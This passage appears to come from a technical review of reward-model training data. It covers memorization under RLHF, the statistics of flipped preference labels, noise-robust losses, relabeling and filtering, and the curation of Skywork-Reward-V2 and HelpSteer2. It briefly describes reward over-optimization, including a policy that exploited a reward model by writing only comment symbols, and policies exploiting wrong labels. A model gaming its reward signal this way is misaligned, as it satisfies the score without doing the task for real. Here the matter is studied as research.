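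For annotators, the tests on InstructGPT and PRISM suggest that a random split overstates accuracy by up to about three points, while the test on the summaries found no overstatement. None of these experiments measured the effect of leaving out response models. That effect could well be larger, since in PRISM the response model mattered far more than user traits. The pairs that Verhoeven and colleagues held out came from new users but from the same 21 models, so their accuracy figures may also be too high. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend keeping some groups of users or some response models out of the training data, and Geva and colleagues gave the same advice about annotators seven years earlier.

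### Whether the policy repeats the training data

A reward model produces only a score, so it cannot output a response it has memorized, but the policy trained against it produces text and might learn to reproduce private or proprietary material from the comparisons. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google with code-completion models.

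The dataset consisted of 6,554 generated Python programs, 1,489 of which contained planted, invented file paths with people's names in them. An example counted as memorized if the policy, given its beginning, closely reproduced the rest and a control model never trained on the data did not. The table shows the results for ordinary lines of code and for the planted paths.

| Use of the examples | Ordinary code memorized | Planted paths reproduced |
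|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning of the policy | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training a reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |

The reward model fitted the data closely and clearly separated the paths labeled good from those labeled bad. The policy learned very little of this, because reinforcement learning gives it only a score for each response it writes. Results were similar with larger models and with ordinary text.

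Weakening the KL penalty did not make the policy produce the memorized text either. Instead, the policy collapsed into writing only the hash sign that begins a Python comment. Comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the data, and every ordinary example had a positive label, so the reward model had probably learned from this artifact of the dataset to score comments highly.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Pappu and colleagues found that policies trained with one such method, IPO, memorized 18% to 20% of the ordinary code but only 0.6% of the planted paths. The best-known method of this kind is DPO. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that it was easier to infer whether a given comparison had been in the training data from a policy trained with DPO than from one trained with a separate reward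 model and PPO.

The 0.9% figure may be too low, because it counts only near copies. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted an open model to generate text and searched its training data for matches. They found at least ten times as much memorized material when they matched passages by meaning as when they compared them character by character. One generated arithmetic problem differed from a training example mainly in its wrong answer options, but scored well below the usual threshold for a near copy. They studied demonstrations and reinforcement learning data, and nobody has yet run the same search on the comparisons used to train a reward model.

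## Training on deliberately corrupted labels

In an ordinary preference dataset, nobody knows which labels are mistakes. If a reward model can fit a pair only by memorizing it, the label may be wrong, or it may record an honest but unusual preference. Researchers therefore deliberately corrupt a known share of the labels and measure the effect. When they flip labels at random, a short calculation predicts much of what they find.

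### What random flips cost

Suppose judges prefer response A to response B with probability p, and someone then flips a share e of all labels at random. A label now favors A if the judge chose A and the label stayed as it was, or if the judge chose B and the flip reversed it. The probability of this is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.25, the result is 0.65. A is still ahead, but its lead over 0.5 has halved from 0.30 to 0.15. Flips always multiply this lead by 1 − 2e, so the better response stays ahead as long as e is below 0.5. When e is exactly 0.5, the labels carry no information, and when e is higher, the worse response is ahead.

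Randomly flipping labels shrinks the preferred response's lead, so detecting it takes more labels. Let p be the probability that a clean label favors a given response, e the fraction of labels flipped, and q the probability after flipping. Each label then carries (1 − 2e)² / [q(1 − q)] of statistical information about p, compared with 1 / [p(1 − p)] for a clean label. For evenly matched responses, p and q are both one half, so the information falls by a factor of (1 − 2e)². Flipping 25% of the labels therefore leaves a quarter of the information, and a developer needs four times as many labels to compensate. The proportional loss is larger for pairs in which one response is clearly preferred.

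| True preference for A | Preference after 25% flips | Labels needed, relative to clean data | True score gap | Gap that best fits the flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 times | 0 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 0.62 | 5 times | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 9 times | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.745 | 77 times | 4.6 | 1.07 |

When one response nearly always wins, its rare losses in clean data show how strong the preference is. Flipped labels add false losses that obscure the real ones. Clear-cut pairs still need the fewest labels if the aim is only to find the better response. For a 90% preference, putting the majority two standard errors above one half takes about 21 labels with flips instead of 2 without them. For a 55% preference, it takes about 1,600 instead of 400.

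Flips also compress the scores. When 25% of labels are flipped, the learned gap between two directly compared responses can't exceed log 3, or 1.10, and wide gaps shrink more than narrow ones. This can put two responses in the wrong order if judges never compared them directly. Suppose response A's true score is 4 points above C's and B's is 3 points above C's. Judges compared A with C directly, but linked B to C only through a chain of three comparisons, each between responses 1 point apart. After the flips, A's gap over C shrinks to 1.05, while each gap in B's chain shrinks to 0.47. B then scores 1.41 above C and outranks A, no matter how many labels are collected.

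### Accuracy with corrupted labels

In 2024, Shen and colleagues flipped labels in their four public datasets and found that reward models held up well until 30 to 40% of labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the loss because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that kept 89% of a best accuracy of 70% would score about 62%, losing two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. In the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's comparisons, a best accuracy of 70% would have fallen to 55%.

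The models' predicted probabilities also moved toward one half, as the formula implies. When 30% of labels are flipped, the best-fitting probabilities all lie between 0.3 and 0.7. On UltraFeedback, a measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident. Because corrupting labels can improve calibration, better calibration is poor evidence of cleaner data.

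In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) corrupted graded labels. Judges had rated each pair of responses on a seven-level scale from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model for five epochs on 8,677 such pairs from HelpSteer2, and the model learned where each level begins and ends on its own score scale. They tried two kinds of corruption at several rates and tested each model on two accuracy benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

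| Share of labels corrupted | Random level: RewardBench / RM-Bench | Shift by one level: RewardBench / RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 / 0.654 | 0.843 / 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 / 0.655 | 0.828 / 0.673 |
| 50% | 0.757 / 0.629 | 0.829 / 0.669 |
| 75% | 0.722 / 0.597 | 0.808 / 0.655 |
| 100% | 0.532 / 0.452 | 0.846 / 0.647 |

The "random" labels were drawn uniformly from the seven levels. Such a draw favors the right response three times in seven, favors the wrong one equally often, and is otherwise a tie. Randomizing half the labels therefore weakens the average preference about as much as flipping a quarter of them. The fall from 0.843 to 0.757 thus reflects noise comparable to 25% flips, which is a more ordinary level than "half the labels random" sounds.

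Differences of a few points between neighboring rows may be due to chance. The score on RewardBench's reasoning questions was 0.619 with half the labels random, 0.724 with three-quarters random, and 0.668 when the labels contained no information.

Shifting every label by one level, up or down with equal probability, did no visible harm. Afsharrad and colleagues call this systematic noise and attribute the result to the learned boundaries, which they say absorb annotators' biases. But the shifts had no consistent direction, and none reversed a preference, since a label of +1 could become 0 or +2 but not −1. A fairer test of bias would shift every label the same way, or shift the labels of certain annotators.

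### Noise that depends on the pair

Real labeling mistakes are more common on long answers, difficult subjects and responses of similar quality. An average error rate doesn't show this concentration, which affects whether more data helps. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the better response still wins most of its comparisons, and a reward model can learn to prefer it given enough data. But if all of those errors fall in a quarter of the pairs, where judges are wrong 80% of the time, the model will learn the wrong preference on those pairs, and more labels will reinforce it.

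*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against methods that assume one error rate for all examples. It also estimates the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that uses a model's predictions to flag labels that look wrong.

| Dataset | Who judged | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 1.4% |
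| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | people | 39.0% |
| SHP (Stanford, from Reddit votes) | people | 47.8% |

The two highest figures can't be rates of random error. With 47.8% of labels flipped at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 52% of them, yet Meta's Llama 2 reward model matched 80% on the Stanford data. It also matched 72% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, where 39% flips would allow at most 61%. The figures are probably so high because Pan and colleagues score single responses rather than pairs. Their version of HH-RLHF has 321,600 samples, about twice the number of pairs in its training set. If each response has its own label of "chosen" or "rejected", a good answer that lost to a better one appears to be mislabeled.

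SelectiveRM is meant to limit the effect of wrong labels by matching labeled examples with the model's current predictions. A match is better when the two texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. SelectiveRM finds the best overall matching but can leave out a set share of the examples, which then have no influence on that training step. If about 20% of labels are wrong, it leaves out about 20% of the examples, mainly those whose labels conflict with the model's predictions for similar texts.

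With 20% of training labels flipped, this method cut the mean squared error on clean test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best earlier method came close, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062 respectively. Policies trained against the new reward model also gave safer answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on one benchmark and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another.

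These results provide little evidence about noise that depends on the pair, because Pan and colleagues describe the injected noise as fixed flip rates for positive and negative labels. The reward model was also only a small network on top of fixed features from an existing reward model, which already separated good responses from bad ones. The method would probably struggle with pair-dependent noise because it identifies a wrong label by its disagreement with similar examples. If judges make the same mistake on all of those examples, a correct label would be the one that disagrees. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

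### From the reward model to the policy

A slightly less accurate reward model may be much easier for a policy to exploit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this in 2023 by adding noise to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's simulation. Coste and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter gold model label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then mislabeled 25% of the pairs to imitate human disagreement. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways.

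Suppose the five models give one response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9, and give another response 3 from every model.

- The mean favors the first response, 3.4 to 3, because of a single outlier.
- The worst case takes the lowest score and favors the second response, 3 to 2.
- The uncertainty-weighted score subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of 0.5, the first response drops to −0.5 and the second stays at 3.

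In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% without noise and up to about 75% with it. Under noise, the ensemble mean still led to over-optimization, while the other two methods did not. In reinforcement learning, they needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent over-optimization, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the final policy.

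Flipped labels made the five models disagree more from the start. When the policy trained on their mean score, the variance of their scores grew by a further factor of 2.5, a sign that the policy was finding responses that some models overrated. With the uncertainty penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%. This protection depends on the models making different mistakes. All five learned from the same labels, so a mistake that judges make consistently would appear in all five, and neither the minimum nor the variance would reveal it.

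Running five reward models also takes a lot of compute. WARM, a method from 2024, averages the weights of several reward models into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single model. However, the averaged network gives only one score per response, so it can't be used to penalize responses on which the models disagree.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how policy quality falls as noise rises. They trained 770-million-parameter policies on summaries and dialogues with DPO, which skips the separate reward model, and used an 11-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the policy's win rate over its starting point by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points.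 The policy still won more than half of its comparisons with the starting point at 45% noise, but fewer than half at 50%.

The curve steepens roughly as expected from the flip formula. Flipping the first 10% of labels removes 36% of the information in evenly matched pairs. Raising the flip rate from 30% to 40% removes three-quarters of the information that is left, which is like cutting the dataset to a quarter of its size. Raising it from 40% to 45% removes three-quarters of the remainder.

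Gao, Alon and Metzler tried three kinds of noise: random flips, flips that were more likely when the gold scores were close, and labels from a judge whose scores contained random error. All three did about the same harm at the same noise rate. This seems to contradict the argument that noise on particular pairs is worse. However, in their simulation the better response in every pair was still more likely to be labeled the winner, and they did not test a judge who is usually wrong about some kind of response.

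More recent work mostly concerns policies trained with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that flipped rewards weaken the policy's learning signal. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives the familiar factor of 1 − 2e for when one random decision reverses the rewards of a whole group of responses. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), policies trained with up to 30% corrupted rewards performed close to those trained with clean rewards in most settings. At higher corruption rates, tolerance varied widely, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science at 70%.

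This does not justify accepting 70% wrong labels in a preference dataset, where randomly flipping more than 50% of the labels reverses the preference. Also, if a faulty check errs independently each time, its errors average out over many responses. But a reward model that has learned from a wrong label repeats the error every time, so a policy can learn to exploit it.

### Soft labels and symmetric losses

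The simplest defense is label smoothing, which keeps any single label from pushing the score gap between two responses toward infinity. But on average, using a target of 0.9 instead of 1 has the same effect on the loss as randomly flipping a tenth of the labels. Label smoothing therefore cannot undo noise already in the labels, and it compresses the scores further.

A second approach corrects the loss for a known flip rate, e. It subtracts the average contribution of the wrong labels and divides the result by 1 − 2e. With enough data, this gives the same result as training on clean labels, but at a 40% flip rate the division also multiplies the sampling error by five.

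Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, replace the loss itself. Let z be the score of the labeled winner minus that of the loser. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant K. With a share e of labels flipped, the average loss on a pair becomes

(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + eK.

Under a symmetric loss, flipping labels shrinks the loss and adds a constant, but doesn't change which scores minimize it. The usual logistic loss lacks this property because it grows without limit on confident errors. The sigmoid loss, 1 / (1 + exp(z)), is symmetric and never exceeds 1, so leaving a hard-to-fit label unfitted adds little to the total loss.

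In the first experiment, small networks learned to pick the larger of two handwritten digits. With 30% of labels flipped, accuracy was 66.2% with the logistic loss and 80.9% with the sigmoid loss. The networks trained for a hundred epochs, long enough to memorize many wrong labels, which probably widened the difference. Next, a 3-billion-parameter language model was trained for one epoch on 20,000 comparisons, again with DPO-style training. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses.

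| Loss | Anthropic data: 0% / 20% / 40% flipped | UltraFeedback: 0% / 20% / 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 / 81.8 / 79.6 | 60.3 / 58.3 / 55.5 |
| Soft labels | 84.3 / 80.8 / 79.7 | 60.2 / 56.8 / 54.4 |
| Corrected for the true flip rate | 84.4 / 81.6 / 79.7 | 60.4 / 58.1 / 55.2 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 / 84.4 / 82.1 | 63.3 / 63.5 / 60.7 |

Soft labels and the correction did no better than the standard loss, even though the correction used the true flip rate. The sigmoid loss did best throughout, but it already led by 3 points on UltraFeedback with no labels flipped, so only about 2 points of its 5.2-point lead with 40% of labels flipped are clearly due to robustness against the added noise. The ten random seeds varied the generated responses but not the training, so the results don't show how much performance would vary between training runs.

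Symmetric losses recover which response is better but not by how much, which matters for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-N. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct order is enough for the policy to improve on its starting point, but they don't prove that it reaches the best available policy. The proof assumes that any two responses might appear together in the data, which is far from true of real datasets. It also assumes that label errors don't depend on the pair, which they name as a limitation.

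### Relabeling and filtering

Another remedy is to look for the bad labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons in different random orders and averaged the ten score gaps (chosen minus rejected) for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so the rejected response scored higher on average even after the models had trained on the label.

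To check the vote, the researchers had GPT-4 judge the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gap, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The researchers then split the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two performed at about chance. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths improved accuracy considerably.

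The vote clearly finds labels that contradict the rest of the data, but these labels are not always wrong. If the voting models overrate long answers, as Verhoeven and colleagues' models did, the vote could flag a correct label that favored a short answer. Flipping that label would remove evidence against the models' bias. GPT-4 is only a partial check, because it may share this bias. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also used GPT-4 to clean the validation set for their analysis, so some of the improvement may be closer agreement with GPT-4.

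When a reward model was trained only on the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps, its training loss quickly fell to zero while its validation loss rose. Soft labels prevented this and improved accuracy, so they may be more useful against overconfidence on easy pairs than against wrong labels.

Filtering drops doubtful pairs instead of changing them. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept only pairs on which the gold model was confident that one response was better. A confidence threshold of 0.8 improved the policy under both kinds of noise that concentrate on close pairs, even though it removed more than half of the data. It did not help against random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the policy worse. Stronger KL penalties and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) did not help against any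 of the three kinds of noise.

This filter relied on gold scores, which no developer has, so a practical filter must estimate confidence from models trained on the noisy labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports some success on Anthropic's data, where a reward model trained only on pairs classified as robust led to a better policy than one trained on the full set.

Another option is to limit a label's influence without judging whether it is right. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives each comparison an uncertainty score u, which is high when earlier data contains little information about that kind of comparison. The comparison's weight is the smaller of 1 and χ/u, where χ is a threshold fixed in advance. With χ = 0.5, a comparison with u = 2 has a weight of 0.25. This would protect against the lone wrong label in the three-option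 example, but it would also slow learning from correct labels on unfamiliar responses. So far, support for this method is theoretical.

### Errors and real disagreements

All of these methods treat a label that differs from the expected answer as an error. This is reasonable when the answer can be checked. For example, if a judge prefers a response that names the wrong president, flipping the label corrects an error.

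In one of the ambiguous pairs that Wang, Zheng and colleagues print, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The ten models' average gap was 0.003. Neither choice would be a mistake, and a target of one half describes the pair better than either label.

Other disputes reflect stable differences between people. Suppose 80% of users want a direct answer to a medical question and 20% want to be told to see a doctor. The reward model should learn a preference probability of 0.8 for the direct answer, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.4. If a filter removes the minority's labels or a majority vote flips them, the remaining labels are unanimous and training pushes the gap up without limit. The ranking stays the same, but a policy trained on the scores will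 be optimized as if all users agreed.

Even when everyone agrees on which response is better, careless judges can produce the same 80–20 split by picking the wrong one a fifth of the time. With one label per pair, no method can distinguish carelessness from real disagreement. Labels from several judges per pair would reveal the split but not its cause. To find the cause, a developer would have to show the same judges the same pair again, because careless judges will often change their answer and those with a real preference will usually repeat it.

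## Skywork-Reward-V2 and the curation of millions of comparisons

A developer can afford several judges per pair for thousands of comparisons, but not for millions. Skywork AI tried a compromise for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of reward models from July 2025. People carefully checked a small share of a pool of 40 million pairs, and models guided by those checks sorted the rest. This process kept 26 million pairs. The best standard model, with 8 billion parameters, beat every earlier open reward model, including those with 70 billion, on all seven benchmarks the company used.

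### The human-checked stage

The developers drew the pool from more than 40 public datasets. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models, and nearly three-quarters of the prompts are requests for information or help with code. The developers removed duplicates and any pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt.

The first stage started from 80,000 pairs in an earlier Skywork dataset and accumulated roughly a million over eight rounds. Language models wrote a short brief for each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what the user probably wanted, and how to judge it. Annotators then picked the better response. They had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. They discarded pairs when they could not decide.

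Each round then had three steps:

1. Train a reward model on pairs labeled by language models, and test it on the human-checked pairs.
2. For each human-checked pair, fetch similar pairs from the unchecked pool. The number is eight if the reward model got the pair wrong, four if it gave the right answer a probability of 0.6, and one if it gave 0.9.
3. Have several language models vote on the fetched pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

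Human guidance and well-matched examples raised language models' agreement with the human-checked labels from 75% to 93% on objective pairs and from 63% to 84% on subjective ones. People working without search engines or chatbots agreed with the labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total. At the stated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, the total would be between $8,000 and $84,000, although some annotators were authors who received no extra pay.

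### Keeping, relabeling and reversing

The second stage used no new human labels. The developers ran two kinds of check on the remaining pairs, about 39 million in total. In one, the best reward model from the first stage compared the two responses in each pair. If it agreed with the existing label, the developers left the pair unchanged. If it disagreed, the language models judged the pair again with human-checked examples in the prompt. The other check used a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. A pair passed if both this model and either the first reward model or the language models agreed with its label. About 5 million pairs passed this way without relabeling.

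The developers also swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 14 million discarded pairs and added the reversed pairs to the 26 million. An experimental model trained on the combined data averaged 88.6 over the seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the standard 8-billion-parameter model.

To test the filter, people judged a random sample of its decisions. They agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals, so the reversed labels were, if anything, more accurate than the kept ones. When the developers used two older Skywork reward models as the filter instead, people agreed with only 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversals. With a filter of that quality, discarding doubtful pairs would be better than reversing them.

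### What uncurated pairs added

The final models trained for one epoch in batches of 10,240, so 26 million pairs gave only about 2,500 updates. The learning rate was constant at 3 × 10⁻⁶. Earlier experiments used batches of 256 and a decaying learning rate. The larger batch did not change the final scores, but it reduced computation by about 35%.

The developers used an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, to measure the effect of curation. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks as the first stage progressed. RewardBench 2 is missing because it did not exist yet.

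| Pairs collected up to | No curation | Filtered by models alone | Filtered with human guidance | Human guidance plus reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage left the reward model no better than the one trained on the starting data alone. Going from 80,000 pairs to 12 million is about seven doublings, which would have added about 8 points at the rate of 1.1 points per doubling that OpenAI found with human labels in 2020. The two experiments used different tests, however.

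Filtering by models alone gained only a few points, and even that gain probably depended partly on human input. The filter included the best reward model from each round of the main pipeline, which had been trained on labels made with human guidance. A filter with no human input might have done worse.

After training on 1.8% of the 16 million curated pairs, or about 290,000, the 8-billion-parameter reward model had a higher average score than the previous best open model, INF Tech's 70-billion-parameter model. The developers fairly credit the quality of the data rather than its volume, but the pipeline that produced those pairs had already taken months of human work to build. More curated data continued to help. The finished model averages 86.1 on the same six benchmarks, although by then the developers had also started using stronger language models as judges.

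Testing each part of the pipeline over all eight rounds was too expensive, so the developers ran these tests only in the first round. Filtering by language models raised the average score by 0.1 points, and adding matched human examples to the models' prompts raised it by another 0.9. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points.

The information and tools annotators had also mattered. In a separate test, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. It reached 72.1 when they also had the brief, and 74.2 with the full procedure, which included search and other tools. The same annotators worked under all three conditions but on a different set of pairs each time, and reward models trained on these sets before the test had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided judgment could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain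 from the full procedure is unlikely to be.

### Public datasets alone and combined

The developers also trained one reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets, and another on all of them together.

| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Chatbot Arena votes | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 preference mix (1B version) | 84.2 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 69.4 |
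| All datasets combined | 79.5 | 65.8 | 65.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 83.7 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | 74.5 | 52.2 | 69.4 | 61.7 |

The OLMo 2 mix, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its open language models, did better alone than all the datasets combined. The developers conclude that simply accumulating pairs does not improve a reward model. Their results support this, but they don't show that combining datasets does harm, because the 0.5-point difference is smaller than the one they saw between supposedly equivalent sets of pairs.

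Malik and colleagues got the opposite result with the Tulu and Skywork mixes: combining them beat using either one alone on every base model. Both mixes were carefully chosen and had different strengths, with Tulu better for factuality and Skywork better for safety and staying on topic. The Skywork developers combined almost every popular dataset, including some that did very badly alone. One of these, made from Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, averaged 44.8 and scored 51.3 on RewardBench, barely better than chance.

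The best dataset also depends on the benchmark. The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes was the best at predicting other Chatbot Arena votes, but it was near the bottom on several other benchmarks.

### HelpSteer2 and repeated ratings

NVIDIA took the opposite approach, with a small dataset and several ratings for every response. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If their helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart, two more annotators rated the response, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed most closely.

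The team and its contractor also clarified the instructions for difficult cases, removed unreliable annotators, and dropped about 10% of the samples because their ratings still differed too much. In all, they excluded about half of the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 when ratings are identical, rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Part of that rise is automatic, because discarding ratings that disagree raises agreement among the rest.

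The reward model learned to predict the five ratings instead of which response won. The team trained it for two epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The table compares it with models trained from the same Llama 3 70B base on other public datasets. "Older preference sets" refers to the part of RewardBench that the team reported separately.

| Training data | RewardBench (main categories) | Older preference sets |
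|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 66.5 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 66.7 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 73.9 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer (the first version) | 66.1 | 67.7 |

HelpSteer2 leads the first HelpSteer by 22.7 points. Both datasets use the same five ratings, so the format of the labels cannot explain the gap. The first version had only one annotator per response, but its responses were also weaker, a third as long, and all from a single model. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of careful ratings from that of better and more varied responses. On the older preference sets, which consist largely of ordinary human choices, HelpSteer2 had no advantage.

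HelpSteer2's small size is a disadvantage on harder tests. In the Skywork comparison, it came within half a point of the OLMo 2 mix on the first RewardBench but was 9.9 points behind on RewardBench 2. That comparison used a smaller base model and reduced the five ratings to a winner and a loser, which discarded much of the information NVIDIA had paid for. But *WorldPM* found a similar pattern with a 72-billion-parameter model. Without forum pretraining, 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs gave 96.7% accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with 97.5% for 800,000 pairs from another collection. On a harder mathematics test, the figures were 69.9% and 79.4%.

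### Filtering forum votes

*WorldPM* had shown, with 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, that more data helps reward models spot planted flaws and helps large ones judge checkable answers, but does not help on matters of taste. It also found that the source of the data mattered a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4% on RewardBench after training on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, compared with 77.0% after training on the same number from Reddit and 69.0% from Quora.

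They then removed every pair whose label contradicted an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model. On the Quora data, this raised the RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4%. On Stack Exchange, where moderation is stricter, it raised the score only from 84.4% to 84.9%. Filtering therefore helps much more when the source is poor, and Skywork's large gains may partly reflect the mixed quality of its pool.

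A reward model trained only on the Stack Exchange pairs that the filter rejected most strongly scored 15.8% on RewardBench. With its answers reversed, it would have scored 84.2%, nearly the same as the 85.4% from the pairs that the filter favored most, so the removed pairs were not random noise. This fits Skywork's success with reversed pairs, but Wang, Lin and colleagues interpret the result differently. They argue that the filter keeps whatever matches its own criteria and that the rejected votes may be real preferences, and they decided not to filter.

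The paper's own results give the filter some support. The model trained on the rejected pairs also matched only 37.3% of Chatbot Arena votes. Those votes came from people, not a reward model, so other people tended to side with the filter too. The Stack Exchange voters weren't necessarily mistaken, since people who vote on a programming answer may want something different from people trying out a chatbot.

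The AI judge's preferences also affect how much training data seems to be enough. When the 72-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 256 responses, results on AlpacaEval peaked after 600,000 training pairs. Results on Arena Hard, which also uses an AI judge, kept improving until about 10 million. The Arena Hard judge is instructed to value concise answers, and the reward model had gradually learned to rely less on length. The AlpacaEval judge has no such instructions and tends to favor long answers.

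### Other explanations for Skywork's scores

**Base models.** Training on the same 26 million pairs gave an average score of 85.8 with Llama 3.1 8B and 79.3 with Qwen3 8B, so the choice of base model can matter as much as a lot of data. But it doesn't explain the improvement over Skywork's earlier reward models, since one of those was also built on Llama 3.1 8B and averaged only 69.1.

A filter that keeps the labels matching its own predictions and reverses the others leaves nearly every pair with the label it predicted. The 40-million-pair version therefore comes close to copying the judgments of other models, as Cohere did when it relabeled the first-stage data for *Command A*. The language models that labeled Skywork's data averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks when they voted together, almost the same as the standard reward model's 85.8. The language models were better at checking correctness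 and worse at predicting human votes. Much of the apparent benefit of more comparisons may come from copying strong judges more thoroughly.

Filtering the training data for runs of 13 words shared with the benchmarks does not catch reworded questions. The developers later searched for runs as short as five words, in responses as well as prompts, and found no real overlap among the new matches, but a paraphrase could still go undetected. The model's first place on RewardBench 2 is better evidence that overlap does not explain its scores, because most of that benchmark's prompts were unreleased.

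Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. Most benchmarks also consist of pairs with a clear answer, so the curation may have made the training data more like the tests. The developers acknowledge that their procedure may miss minority preferences. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with 81.2% of the human judgments in a private set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, but the developers do not describe how contentious those pairs were.

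The developers changed the number of pairs, the labels, the judges and the share of difficult examples between the starting model and the final one. The first-round tests show that human checking helped most at that point, but they can't show how much each change contributed to the final score.

### RewardBench 2 and judges that learn from few pairs

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scores 84.1, the highest in the RewardBench 2 table that Malik and colleagues published. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model that grades responses against written criteria, is second at 82.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* still listed Skywork's model well ahead of the other reward models that output a single score.

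Some judges that write out criteria or reasoning now outperform the Skywork models with far less preference data. The best result comes from *Auto-Rubric* (2025), which extracts a rubric, or list of grading criteria, from preference pairs and gives it to a language model without further training. With such a rubric, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 86.9 on RewardBench 2, above both the standard Skywork model and the 40-million-pair version, which scored 86.5.

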